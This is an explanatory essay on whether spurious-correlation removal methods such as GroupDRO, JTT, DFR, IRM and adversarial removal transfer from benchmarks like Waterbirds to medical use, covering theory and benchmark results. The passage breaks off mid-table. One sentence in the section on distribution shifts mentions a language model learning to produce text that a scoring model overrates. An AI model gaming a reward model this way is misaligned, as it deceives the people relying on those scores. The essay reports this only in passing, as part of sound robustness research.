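# Whether methods that remove spurious correlations transfer from benchmarks to safety-critical use

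## What is removed, how, and what transfer would mean

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, or "toxic" or "not toxic" to an online comment. Training adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels, and any cue that correlates with a label helps, even if it is irrelevant to the task. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and may not hold elsewhere. A cue of this kind is called a shortcut once a model relies on it.

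Shortcuts turn up in places where errors matter. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, recount how networks meant to detect pneumonia relied on the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. Such tokens are artifacts, shortcuts created by how people collected the data, as are a ruler photographed next to a mole and a scanner's color cast. Other shortcuts come from the subject matter. In collections of online comments, mentions of certain races or religions correlate with toxicity, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe how classifiers do badly on harmless comments that mention those groups.

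A removal method is any change to the data, the training or the model that is meant to end reliance on a shortcut. The literature also speaks of "debiasing" and "artifact removal", and the term covers both. The baseline for all of these methods is ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

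$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer for input $x_i$ is from the label $y_i$. Because the objective averages the loss over examples, a rule that works for nearly all of them and fails on a few scores almost perfectly.

### Waterbirds

The standard illustration is a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs, sorted the species into waterbirds and landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a picture of water or of land. The task is to name the type of bird. In the training data they put 95% of the birds of each type on the matching background, which gives these counts:

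| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The four counts appear in the supplement to Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, and they fit the total of 4,795 and the smallest group of 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues give. (Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers against the wrong groups.)

Each cell of the table is a group: all examples that share a label and a cue value. Group labels are annotations that record each example's cue value. A model that uses only the background, and predicts "waterbird" whenever it contains water, would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95%. But it would be wrong on all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land, so its accuracy in those two groups would be 0%. The field therefore reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the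 group where the model does worst. Real networks are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training with standard settings reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

Developers use a validation set, examples held back from training, to choose settings such as how long to train. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half of the landbirds are on water and half on land, and the same is true of the waterbirds, so the background-only model would score 50% on the raw test images. The published average accuracies still look high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. They warn that a developer would not normally have such a balanced validation set, since one split off at random would be as skewed as the training data. A random validation set of 1,199 images, the size they used, would contain about 14 waterbirds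 on land, so a single image would change the accuracy for that group by seven points.

Three other datasets are often used alongside Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from non-blond celebrities, and the spurious cue is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is negation words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the cue is mentions of demographic groups.

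### What each family of methods changes

The simplest remedy is to change how much each example counts. Reweighting weights each example's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Resampling draws from the four groups equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. All three methods need group labels for the whole training set.

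Reweighting and subsampling aim at the same balanced mix but behave differently in large networks. A network with enough parameters can fit every training image, including the 56 rare ones, and once the loss on an image is close to zero, multiplying it by 62 makes little difference. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that larger models had higher worst-group error under reweighting and lower worst-group error under subsampling. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that these simple techniques matched the specialised methods of the time, and that group labels mattered much more for choosing among trained models than for training them.

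GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average in the objective with a maximum over groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then updates the model by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high loss thus get more influence as training goes on, whereas reweighting fixes the weights beforehand. On MultiNLI the difference was large: fixed weights gave 64.8% in the worst group, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, and GroupDRO gave 77.7%.

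GroupDRO's objective is not enough by itself, because a network that fits every training example has a worst-group training loss near zero, which leaves little to reduce. On CelebA with standard settings, GroupDRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. GroupDRO did better only when Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters (86.7% against 37.8% for ordinary training) or stopped training early. GroupDRO needs group labels for every training example, and also for the validation set, which is used to choose the strength of the penalty.

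Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to do without group labels on the training data. Liu and colleagues first train an ordinary model for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a new model on the data with those examples repeated many times. The first model should rely almost entirely on the background after such brief training, so its errors should come largely from the groups where the background is misleading. This held reasonably well on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the errors, and the errors included 87.5% of all such birds.

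The weak point is the quality of the error set. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the identification step can fail when the initial model overfits, because if it makes no training errors, there are no examples to repeat. Mislabelled examples also produce large losses, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods of this type then amplify wrong labels together with rare groups. JTT also still relies on group labels for choosing its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, JTT's worst-group score on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training.

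Last-layer retraining changes only the final layer of a network. A deep network first turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation, and the final layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of those numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that the representation already contains what the task requires and that the errors come from the final layer's weights. To check, they took a network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds-style data and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without any retraining.

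Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from that result. It trains a network in the ordinary way, discards the final layer, and fits a new one on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set, which it uses both to fit parameters and to choose settings. DFR also depends on the network's representation containing the relevant information. In one artificial dataset, the task was to tell cars from trucks and the spurious cue was a handwritten digit. When the digit matched the label in every training image, a new final layer could not identify the vehicle well. The Waterbirds networks began with an advantage because they had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

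Adversarial removal goes after the representation itself. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which grew out of work by Ganin and Lempitsky in 2015. It attaches two predictors to one shared network: one predicts the label, the other (the adversary) predicts the cue. Both learn normally. Training a network means computing a gradient, the direction in which to change each parameter so that the loss falls, and passing it backwards from the output to the input. When the adversary's gradient reaches the shared network, DANN multiplies it by a negative number, $-\lambda$. The adversary therefore gets better at reading the background while the shared network changes so as to make the background harder to read:

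$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\; L_{\text{label}}(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{cue}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

with $\theta_f$ for the shared network, $\theta_y$ for the label predictor and $\theta_d$ for the adversary. Training needs a cue label for each example that the adversary sees. If the cue is the hospital an image came from, that label usually costs nothing.

When the correlation is strong, removing the cue conflicts with preserving the information needed for the task. In unbalanced Waterbirds data, the type of bird predicts the background correctly 95% of the time, so a representation with no trace of the background could not identify birds reliably. Balancing the groups beforehand eases this conflict. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) includes in its comparison a related method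 that needs less compute. It finds the direction in the representation that goes with the cue and subtracts that component, without an adversary.

Invariance penalties use several sources of data instead of explicit cue labels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the training data into environments, such as hospitals or years, and looks for a representation on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

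$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's score, $R_e$ its average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ a scaling factor fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether the model could lower its loss in that environment by becoming more or less confident. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs from one site and 80% from another. A model that reads only the background should give odds of 19 to 1 at the first site and 4 to 1 at the second. No single score suits both, so the penalty stays above zero. A model that reads only the bird's shape incurs no such penalty if shape indicates the type equally well everywhere. IRM needs an environment label for every training example, and how well it can be expected to work depends heavily on how many environments there are and how they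 differ.

The remaining option is to edit the input by cropping out the ruler, painting over the text marker, swapping the background, or using a generative model to change the cue. The developer must know where the cue is or have a tool that can find it. A developer who erases a cue in training must also erase it in use, or vary it instead, because a model that never sees the cue has no chance to learn to ignore it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network entirely on birds against plain grey and tested it on birds with real backgrounds. Its accuracy in the worst group was 75.2%, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network trained on the correlated backgrounds. A network trained on varied but balanced backgrounds reached 91.9%.

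The table sets out the labels that each family needs. The accuracies are worst-group scores on Waterbirds that Kirichenko and colleagues collected.

| Method | Labels for training data | Labels for validation or held-out data | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% |
| Subsampling | Group labels, all examples | Group labels, to choose settings | 89.1% |
| GroupDRO | Group labels, all examples | Group labels, to choose settings | 91.4% |
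| JTT | None | Group labels, to choose settings | 86.7% |
| DFR | None | Group labels, to fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% |
| Adversarial removal | Cue labels | Usually group labels, to choose settings | – |
| IRM | Environment labels | Usually group labels, to choose settings | – |
| Editing the input | Location of the cue, or a tool that changes it | Usually group labels, to choose settings | – |

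"No group labels" in a paper's title or abstract therefore usually means only that none were used for training. Some methods go further and infer the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues compute a heatmap for each validation image of the pixels that influenced the model's answer, cluster the heatmaps, and treat the clusters as groups. Followed by DFR, this method reached 92.5% on Waterbirds. But the clustered images came from the Waterbirds validation set, where backgrounds are evenly split. Delzer and Bender left the spurious correlation in the validation data, as a hospital with little data would have to, and found that there were too few rare-group examples to choose settings reliably.

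### Shifts that can undo a gain

Worst-group accuracy is a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy in use when the groups' shares change but the examples within each group do not, which Jo and colleagues call subpopulation shift. If the model's accuracy in group $g$ is $a_g$ and that group's share in use is $q_g$, its accuracy in use is $\sum_g q_g a_g$, which cannot fall below the smallest $a_g$, whatever the shares.

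Worst-group accuracy covers cases where the cue becomes rarer or reverses. Liu and colleagues report an ordinary model's accuracy in each Waterbirds group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Weighted by the training mix, these average 97.3%. The same model would score about 86% if the background matched the bird half the time, and about 74% if 95% of the birds stood on the wrong background. A GroupDRO model with 91.4% accuracy in its worst group would score at least 91.4% in each of these mixes, apart from sampling error.

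The guarantee does not extend to a new cue, because it covers only the groups that somebody defined. If each Waterbirds group is split by whether a boat is in the picture, there are eight groups, and a model with 91% accuracy in each of the original four may do far worse in one of the eight. Removing one cue can even cause this kind of failure. Chakraborty and colleagues describe UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car. On this dataset, methods that reduced reliance on one of the cues increased reliance on the other.

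Label prevalence can change as well. If a detector finds 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, 90% of its alarms are correct when half the patients are sick, but only about 32% are correct when 5% are sick. Some removal methods themselves shift prevalence. For example, waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set, and balancing the four groups raises that to 50%, so a model trained on the balanced data will tend to overestimate how common waterbirds are.

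The appearance of the inputs may change while the relation between cue and label stays the same, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera gets a different lens. The examples within each group then differ from those used to measure $a_g$. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a last layer to rely less on backgrounds, but this brought only a small improvement on ImageNet-R, where the main change is in how objects are depicted (as paintings, cartoons and other renditions) rather than in their backgrounds.

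Finally, the model's own output may change the data it receives. A driving model that steers slightly to the left will get camera images from further left, where it may have little training data. People will reword messages that a filter blocks. A language model trained to get high scores from another model will come to produce the kinds of text that the other model scores too highly. A fixed test set cannot contain the inputs that matter in these cases, because they do not exist until the model is running.

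### Staying accurate and beating ordinary training

Suppose a removal method has raised a model's score on a benchmark and a hospital wants to use the model. The method transfers if it still has an advantage over ordinary training under the hospital's conditions. Whether the model is accurate enough for the hospital's task is a separate question. If ordinary training gives 60% accuracy in the worst group at the hospital and the removal method gives 70%, the advantage has transferred, but the model may still be unfit for use on patients. If both give 93%, the model may be good enough, but the group labels and extra work did not improve its accuracy in that group.

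Both require an outside test, which uses data from a site or source that had no part in training or model selection. To show transfer, the test must also compare the debiased model with an ordinary one. Without that comparison, a report that a debiased model reached 93% at another hospital does not show whether the debiasing method transferred.

The answer can also depend on which measure of accuracy one uses. On the Waterbirds training mix, ordinary training has a higher average accuracy than GroupDRO, 97.3% against 93.5%. If GroupDRO's average stays near that level as the mix changes, ordinary training keeps the higher average as long as the background matches the bird in at least about four images in five. A developer who expects the cue to stay reliable in use, and cares only about average accuracy, would have no reason to remove it. In medicine that is rarely defensible, because the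 errors hidden in the average fall on the same small group of patients every time.

The size of any advantage also depends on how well the ordinary model was trained. Published worst-group accuracies for ordinary training on Waterbirds include 60.0% (Sagawa and colleagues), 72.6% (Liu and colleagues) and 76.8% (Chakraborty and colleagues), so GroupDRO's 91.4% is a gain of anywhere from 15 to 31 points. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) shows that the best method differs between benchmarks, and cites two earlier comparisons in which ordinary training proved surprisingly robust once researchers tuned it thoroughly. A fair comparison therefore gives the ordinary model the same architecture, data and tuning effort as the method it is compared with, and the same group-labelled validation set for choosing settings.

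## What theory says removal can achieve

### A case with two cues

Suppose every input carries two cues, each pointing to one of two equally common labels. The real cue matches the label 85% of the time, both in training and in use. The spurious cue matches it 95% of the time in training and a fraction $q$ of the time in use. Among examples with the same label, the two cues are independent.

Suppose a spurious cue is right 95% of the time in training and $q$ of the time in use, a real cue is right 85% of the time in both, and their errors are independent. The cues disagree in 18.5% of training examples, with the spurious cue right in 14.25% (0.95 × 0.15) and the real cue right in 4.25% (0.85 × 0.05). The most accurate predictor on the training data therefore always follows the spurious cue. Removing that cue improves accuracy in use only if $q$ is below 85%.

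Partial removal, like complete removal, raises accuracy only when $q$ is below 0.85. If a method makes the model follow the real cue in a random share $s$ of the disagreements, accuracy in use is $q + s(0.85 - q)$. At a hospital where the spurious cue still matches 90% of the time, complete removal lowers accuracy by five points and half removal by two and a half. Worst-group accuracy would not show this loss, since it is 0% for the predictor that follows the spurious cue and 85% for the one that follows the real cue.

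The argument for removal is strongest when the developer does not know $q$. At $q$ = 50% the spurious cue carries no information, and no predictor can be right more than 85% of the time. No predictor can therefore guarantee more than 85% accuracy across all values of $q$, and the real-cue predictor achieves this maximum. Compared with a predictor that follows the spurious cue, it is ten points less accurate if the training correlation persists and 85 points more accurate if the correlation reverses completely.

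### What pooled data cannot reveal

The calculation assumed that somebody knows which cue is real. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone are not enough to determine this. In their example, cue A matches the label in 75% of the data and cue B in 85%, and the data come from two sources that nobody recorded. A could be the real cue, matching 75% of the time at both sources, while B matches 90% of the time at one and 80% at the other. Or B could be the real cue, matching 85% of the time at both sources, while A matches 80% of the time at one and 70% at the other. Once the sources are pooled, the two possibilities give the same frequencies: both cues are right in 63.75% of cases, only A in 11.25%, only B in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. More data would therefore not help. Their general theorem extends the problem beyond this example.

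Methods that infer groups must therefore rely on an assumption. JTT assumes that a briefly trained model learns the shortcut first. Lin and colleagues tested a related method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which uses an ordinary model to split the training data. They used images of handwritten digits in which shape was the real cue and color was spurious. EIIL reached 67.2% accuracy on test data where the spurious correlation was reversed, but only 17.8% when they swapped the roles of shape and color. IRM, which was given the source of each image, scored 66.4% in the first test and 84.7% in the second.

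Side information such as the time or place of recording can fill the gap under two conditions. First, it must add no information about the label once the real cues are known. Second, for each spurious cue, there must be a way to split the data by the side information so that the cue's relation to the label differs between the groups. Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for their method and, under slightly different technical assumptions, necessary. The date of an X-ray might meet both conditions, but the ward that ordered it might fail the first, because patients in intensive care can be more likely to have pneumonia than their images alone suggest.

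Their results depended on the choice of side information. In classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing, ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy. Their method reached 66.1% with location as side information and 62.5% with climate variables, which themselves help to predict vegetation. In a CelebA task with gender as the spurious cue, one extra attribute left worst-case test accuracy at 47.6%, the same as ordinary training, while seven attributes raised it to 67.3%.

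### How many environments IRM needs

IRM avoids the pooling problem because its data are already divided into environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes how many environments it needs. In the paper's model, real features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the averages of $d_e$ spurious features, given the label, vary between environments. All features have Gaussian noise, and data are unlimited. If the input is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best predictor based on real features when the number of environments exceeds $d_e$. When there are $d_e$ environments or fewer and their spurious-feature averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training error than the best predictor based on real features, so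 IRM selects it instead.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can mistake a combination of spurious features for a real cue. For example, sick patients' images might score on average 2 for a text marker and 1 for a color cast at hospital A, and 1 and 2 at hospital B. Healthy patients' images have the same averages with a minus sign, and the noise is equal. Each feature's average differs between the hospitals, but their sum averages 3 for sick patients at both, so IRM accepts it. A third hospital where both features average 2 for sick patients would reveal the mistake, because the sum there averages 4.

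Images are not linear functions of their underlying features. For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the real features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. With 100 spurious features and one natural definition of "near", it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four training examples in a million, so its IRM penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and it is nearly always wrong if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough. The proof shows that IRM's objective does not exclude such a predictor, but not that training a network would produce one.

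The practical penalty also tests only the model's confidence, which is less than IRM's definition requires. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study a real cue that is right 90% of the time and a spurious one that is right 80% and 75% of the time in two training environments. When the spurious cue was then right only 10% of the time, the squared-error loss was 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for practical IRM with a strong penalty. Adding any number of environments where the spurious cue is right more than 72% of the time would not change the solution.

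All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so the failure affects only their stated probabilities, which matters when a doctor acts on them. The failure also depends on how reliable the real cue is. False solutions appear once it is right more than about 85.4% of the time. If it is right 85% of the time, as in the opening case, the same equations leave only the correct solution and one that always outputs zero, at least among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on colored digits, practical IRM did about as well as ordinary training. They also found that sampling noise can undo the method. In another example, changing the cues' error rates by half a percentage point or less left the strict version of practical IRM with only the zero solution.

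### Which independence to enforce

A developer who has recorded the cue can directly penalize a model's dependence on it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal as a prediction that would not change if the cue were different and all else stayed the same. Ordinary data never contain the same X-ray with and without the hospital's marker, so training has to use a statistical condition instead, and the right condition depends on the causal structure of the data.

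When the label causes the input, as when a disease changes an X-ray, an invariant model's output is independent of the cue among examples with the same label. When the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful, the form of independence depends on why the cue and label are correlated. If they share a common cause, the output is independent of the cue across all examples. If the correlation is purely spurious and comes from how the data were selected, the output is independent of the cue among examples with the same label.

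Confusing the two conditions can reduce accuracy, as the two-cue case shows. Because both cues follow the label, the real-cue predictor answers "yes" for 81.5% of training examples where the spurious cue points to "yes" and for 18.5% of the others. It therefore violates the overall condition, even though it meets the same-label condition exactly. Enforcing the overall condition would rule this predictor out, and the best remaining predictor would be right on only about 54% of the training data. Adversarial removal enforces the overall condition when the adversary doesn't see the label, as in standard DANN.

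Veitch and colleagues saw similar effects in practice. They trained models to recognize clothing reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the spurious cue, and then swapped positive and negative adjectives. The overall penalty made the models more sensitive to the swap. On MultiNLI, the same-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the overall penalty did not improve it.

They also prove that, among invariant predictors, the one with the lowest loss on the training data has the lowest loss at the new site, provided that both sites have the same causal structure and label prevalence and differ only in what produces the spurious correlation. When the input causes the label, the result requires extra assumptions. It does not cover a hospital where the disease is rarer. The theorem also does not guarantee an advantage over ordinary training, which still performs better in the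 two-cue case when $q$ is above 85%.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that meeting the independence condition does not make a model invariant, or even limit how far it is from invariance. For a yes-or-no classifier, the same-label condition amounts to equal error rates across values of the cue, which can conflict with well-calibrated probabilities.

### How a probe can remove the wrong thing

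Adversarial removal and projection both depend on a probe, an auxiliary classifier that predicts the unwanted concept from the representation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use task features even when the concept's own features are enough to predict the concept perfectly.

A representation might have one number for profession, the task, and one for gender, the concept. In the hardest examples, both numbers are +1 or both are −1. In the rest, gender is +3 and profession −1, or gender is −3 and profession +1. A probe can classify everyone's gender correctly using only the gender number, and the nearest examples are then at a distance of 1 from its boundary. Weighting both numbers equally also classifies everyone correctly, and increases that distance to 1.41. If training maximizes this distance,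 as Kumar and colleagues assume, it produces the probe that uses both numbers.

Projection then subtracts the direction that the mixed probe found, which leaves only the difference between the two numbers. A person with +1 for both profession and gender ends up with zero for both. A new person with +1 for profession and +3 for gender ends up with −1 for profession, so a classifier that had ignored gender now gives the wrong answer because of gender. Repeated projections can shrink the whole representation to zero. The probe would have found only the gender direction if the data had also contained people with gender +1 and profession −1, and people with gender −1 and profession +1. Balancing the groups can therefore help, but the balance must hold among the hard examples.

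Adversarial removal can fail in a related way. Kumar and colleagues show two directions that both predict profession perfectly and leave the adversary guessing at gender. Training tends to select the direction with the larger margin for profession, which also contains gender information.

In their experiments on four datasets, projection removed more task information as the correlation grew, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. After adversarial training, most models retained about as much of the concept as models trained normally. The theorems assume a fixed encoder and linear classifiers, so they can't be used to predict how much damage removal would do in a large network. But they do undermine the common inference that a model relied on a concept if its accuracy falls after projection.

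### Penalties that suppress real causes

A penalty on large weights can be used without a probe or environments. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines a model that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of known causes and other features. The other features come from a pretrained network and mix unrecognized causes with shortcuts. Since nobody can tell these apart beforehand, a penalty on the other features' weights affects both.

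The L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, favors a shortcut that combines several causes. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unrecognized causes and the shortcut equals that sum in the training data. Predicting from the causes takes two weights of 1, while predicting from the shortcut takes only one, so L1 selects the shortcut and sets the weights on both causes to zero.

The L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, spreads weight across correlated features. Hong and colleagues present a proof that L2 never increases a shortcut's weight, but in one of their own synthetic tests it increased the model's reliance on the shortcut. For example, suppose the outcome equals one cause with variance 1, and the shortcut equals that cause plus noise with variance 0.1. Ordinary regression gives the cause a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes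 these to about 0.63 and 0.31, shifting some of the model's reliance from the cause to the shortcut. L2 shrinks the penalized weights as a group, but it can increase individual weights.

Causal-effect regularization penalizes each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the outcome. It did well in all three synthetic settings, but Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1, so the method did not have to identify the shortcut itself. The other penalties worked in linear models when the shortcut correlated only with known causes, but failed in the same setting in a neural network. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also harmed prediction. In intensive-care records with ten artificial shortcuts for length of stay, the shortcuts were hard to suppress.

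### Recent guarantees and what they require

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 state when recovery of the real features is possible. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, treat linear models with Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ carry the real relation. Their parameter $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ in the averages of their spurious features. When $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the real part. When the environments vary every spurious direction sufficiently, the number of examples needed per environment scales as

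$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving the differences between environments therefore quadruples the data required. In this setting, varying every direction takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, since the differences between $m$ averages span at most $m-1$ directions. That agrees with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

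Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compute the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments, then report the median of these ranges. A low median is a warning, but a high one does not guarantee success, because some combination of features may still hardly vary. They also construct cases in which, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm could find the real direction from a moderate amount of data, although an exhaustive search would. These are worst cases, and practical data may be easier.

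Stronger assumptions reduce the number of environments needed. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments are enough to generalize to data generated by interventions on the same causal system, assuming that every noise term, meaning every unexplained influence on a variable, shifts in at least two environments. Violations of this assumption can show up in the data.

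*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), which works with a fixed list of predictors, gives three conditions that are sufficient to identify the real predictors under its model of how the data arise. Leaving out a real predictor must break the stability across environments, adding a spurious one must also break it, and spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for a missing real one. Too few environments can easily leave the real set unclear. In two-feature simulations in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two sets of features looked stable across two environments, but only one did after a third environment was added.

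*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) addresses the need to know the causal structure in advance, a problem that Veitch and colleagues raised. It gives guarantees that the correct structure can be identified from the data, and bounds on error in new environments.

Every such guarantee needs a link between the training environments and the setting where the model is used. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of inputs and labels are only assumed to change continuously with an underlying parameter, a relation can be stable across infinitely many training environments and still fail in a new one. If the change is analytic, meaning that behavior over a small range of the parameter determines behavior everywhere, and inputs and labels take finitely many values, two environments are almost always enough to identify the relations that stay stable. This result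 applies to IRM's full definition, not to its practical penalty.

Suppose a developer has X-rays from five hospitals and wants to use IRM without labelling any cue. The linear theorem applies only if the hospitals differ in at most four spurious directions, but an image model's representation often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The developer would also have to know that all five hospitals diagnose pneumonia by the same criteria, since looser criteria at one would make a real cue look unstable. Finally, the relation that was stable at those five must also hold at the sixth hospital, where the model will be used, and data from the first five cannot confirm that it does.

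## Whether standard benchmarks agree on the best method

A developer who cannot verify a method's assumptions can still check how it has performed on other data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that researchers rarely test a new method against the most similar existing ones, so single papers are a weak guide. A few large comparisons give better evidence because they tested many methods on many datasets under equal conditions.

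### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They compared nine methods, including ordinary training, IRM, DANN and a version of GroupDRO that treats domains as groups. For each method, they trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

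In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. The best alternative was CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the representation across domains, at 67.2%. DANN averaged 66.4%, IRM 66.0% and GroupDRO 65.5%. They tried three ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of them. Differences on single datasets were larger, in both directions. DANN was 1.3 points ahead of ordinary training on one dataset, and GroupDRO was 7.5 points behind it on another.

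Their ordinary models also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. They suspect this came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They acknowledge that the same changes might improve other methods too. Even so, some published advantages over ordinary training probably reflected a weak baseline.

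On Colored MNIST, how settings were chosen mattered more than the method. The dataset contains handwritten digits whose color relates to the label differently in each domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they chose by accuracy on the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Ignoring color lowers accuracy on the training domains, so a developer who selects on those domains will tend to discard settings that lead a model to ignore color. Selecting on the hidden domain would already require labelled data from the place of use.

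DomainBed tests only part of the problem of removing spurious correlations. In the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, the domains differ mainly in what the images look like, and the relationship between images and labels is probably the same in every domain. The results are therefore more relevant to a change of scanner or camera than to a change in how a known cue correlates with the label.

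### SubpopBench and missing group labels

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used their SubpopBench suite to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets by worst-group accuracy. They tried 16 random settings per method and reran the best with three random seeds, training over 10,000 models.

They classify only four of the 12 datasets as containing a spurious correlation: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) and CXRMultisite (chest X-rays). They put MultiNLI and CivilComments, two standard tests for removal methods, under other imbalances, such as rare labels or rare cue values.

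The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the methods when no group labels are available in training or validation. Here, methods that need groups use class labels instead, so GroupDRO, for example, gives more weight to the class with the higher loss. CRT retrains the last layer on data with balanced classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CXRMultisite | MIMIC-CXR | NICO++ | Mean of 12 datasets |
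|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 50.1% | 68.6% | 35.0% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 64.9% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
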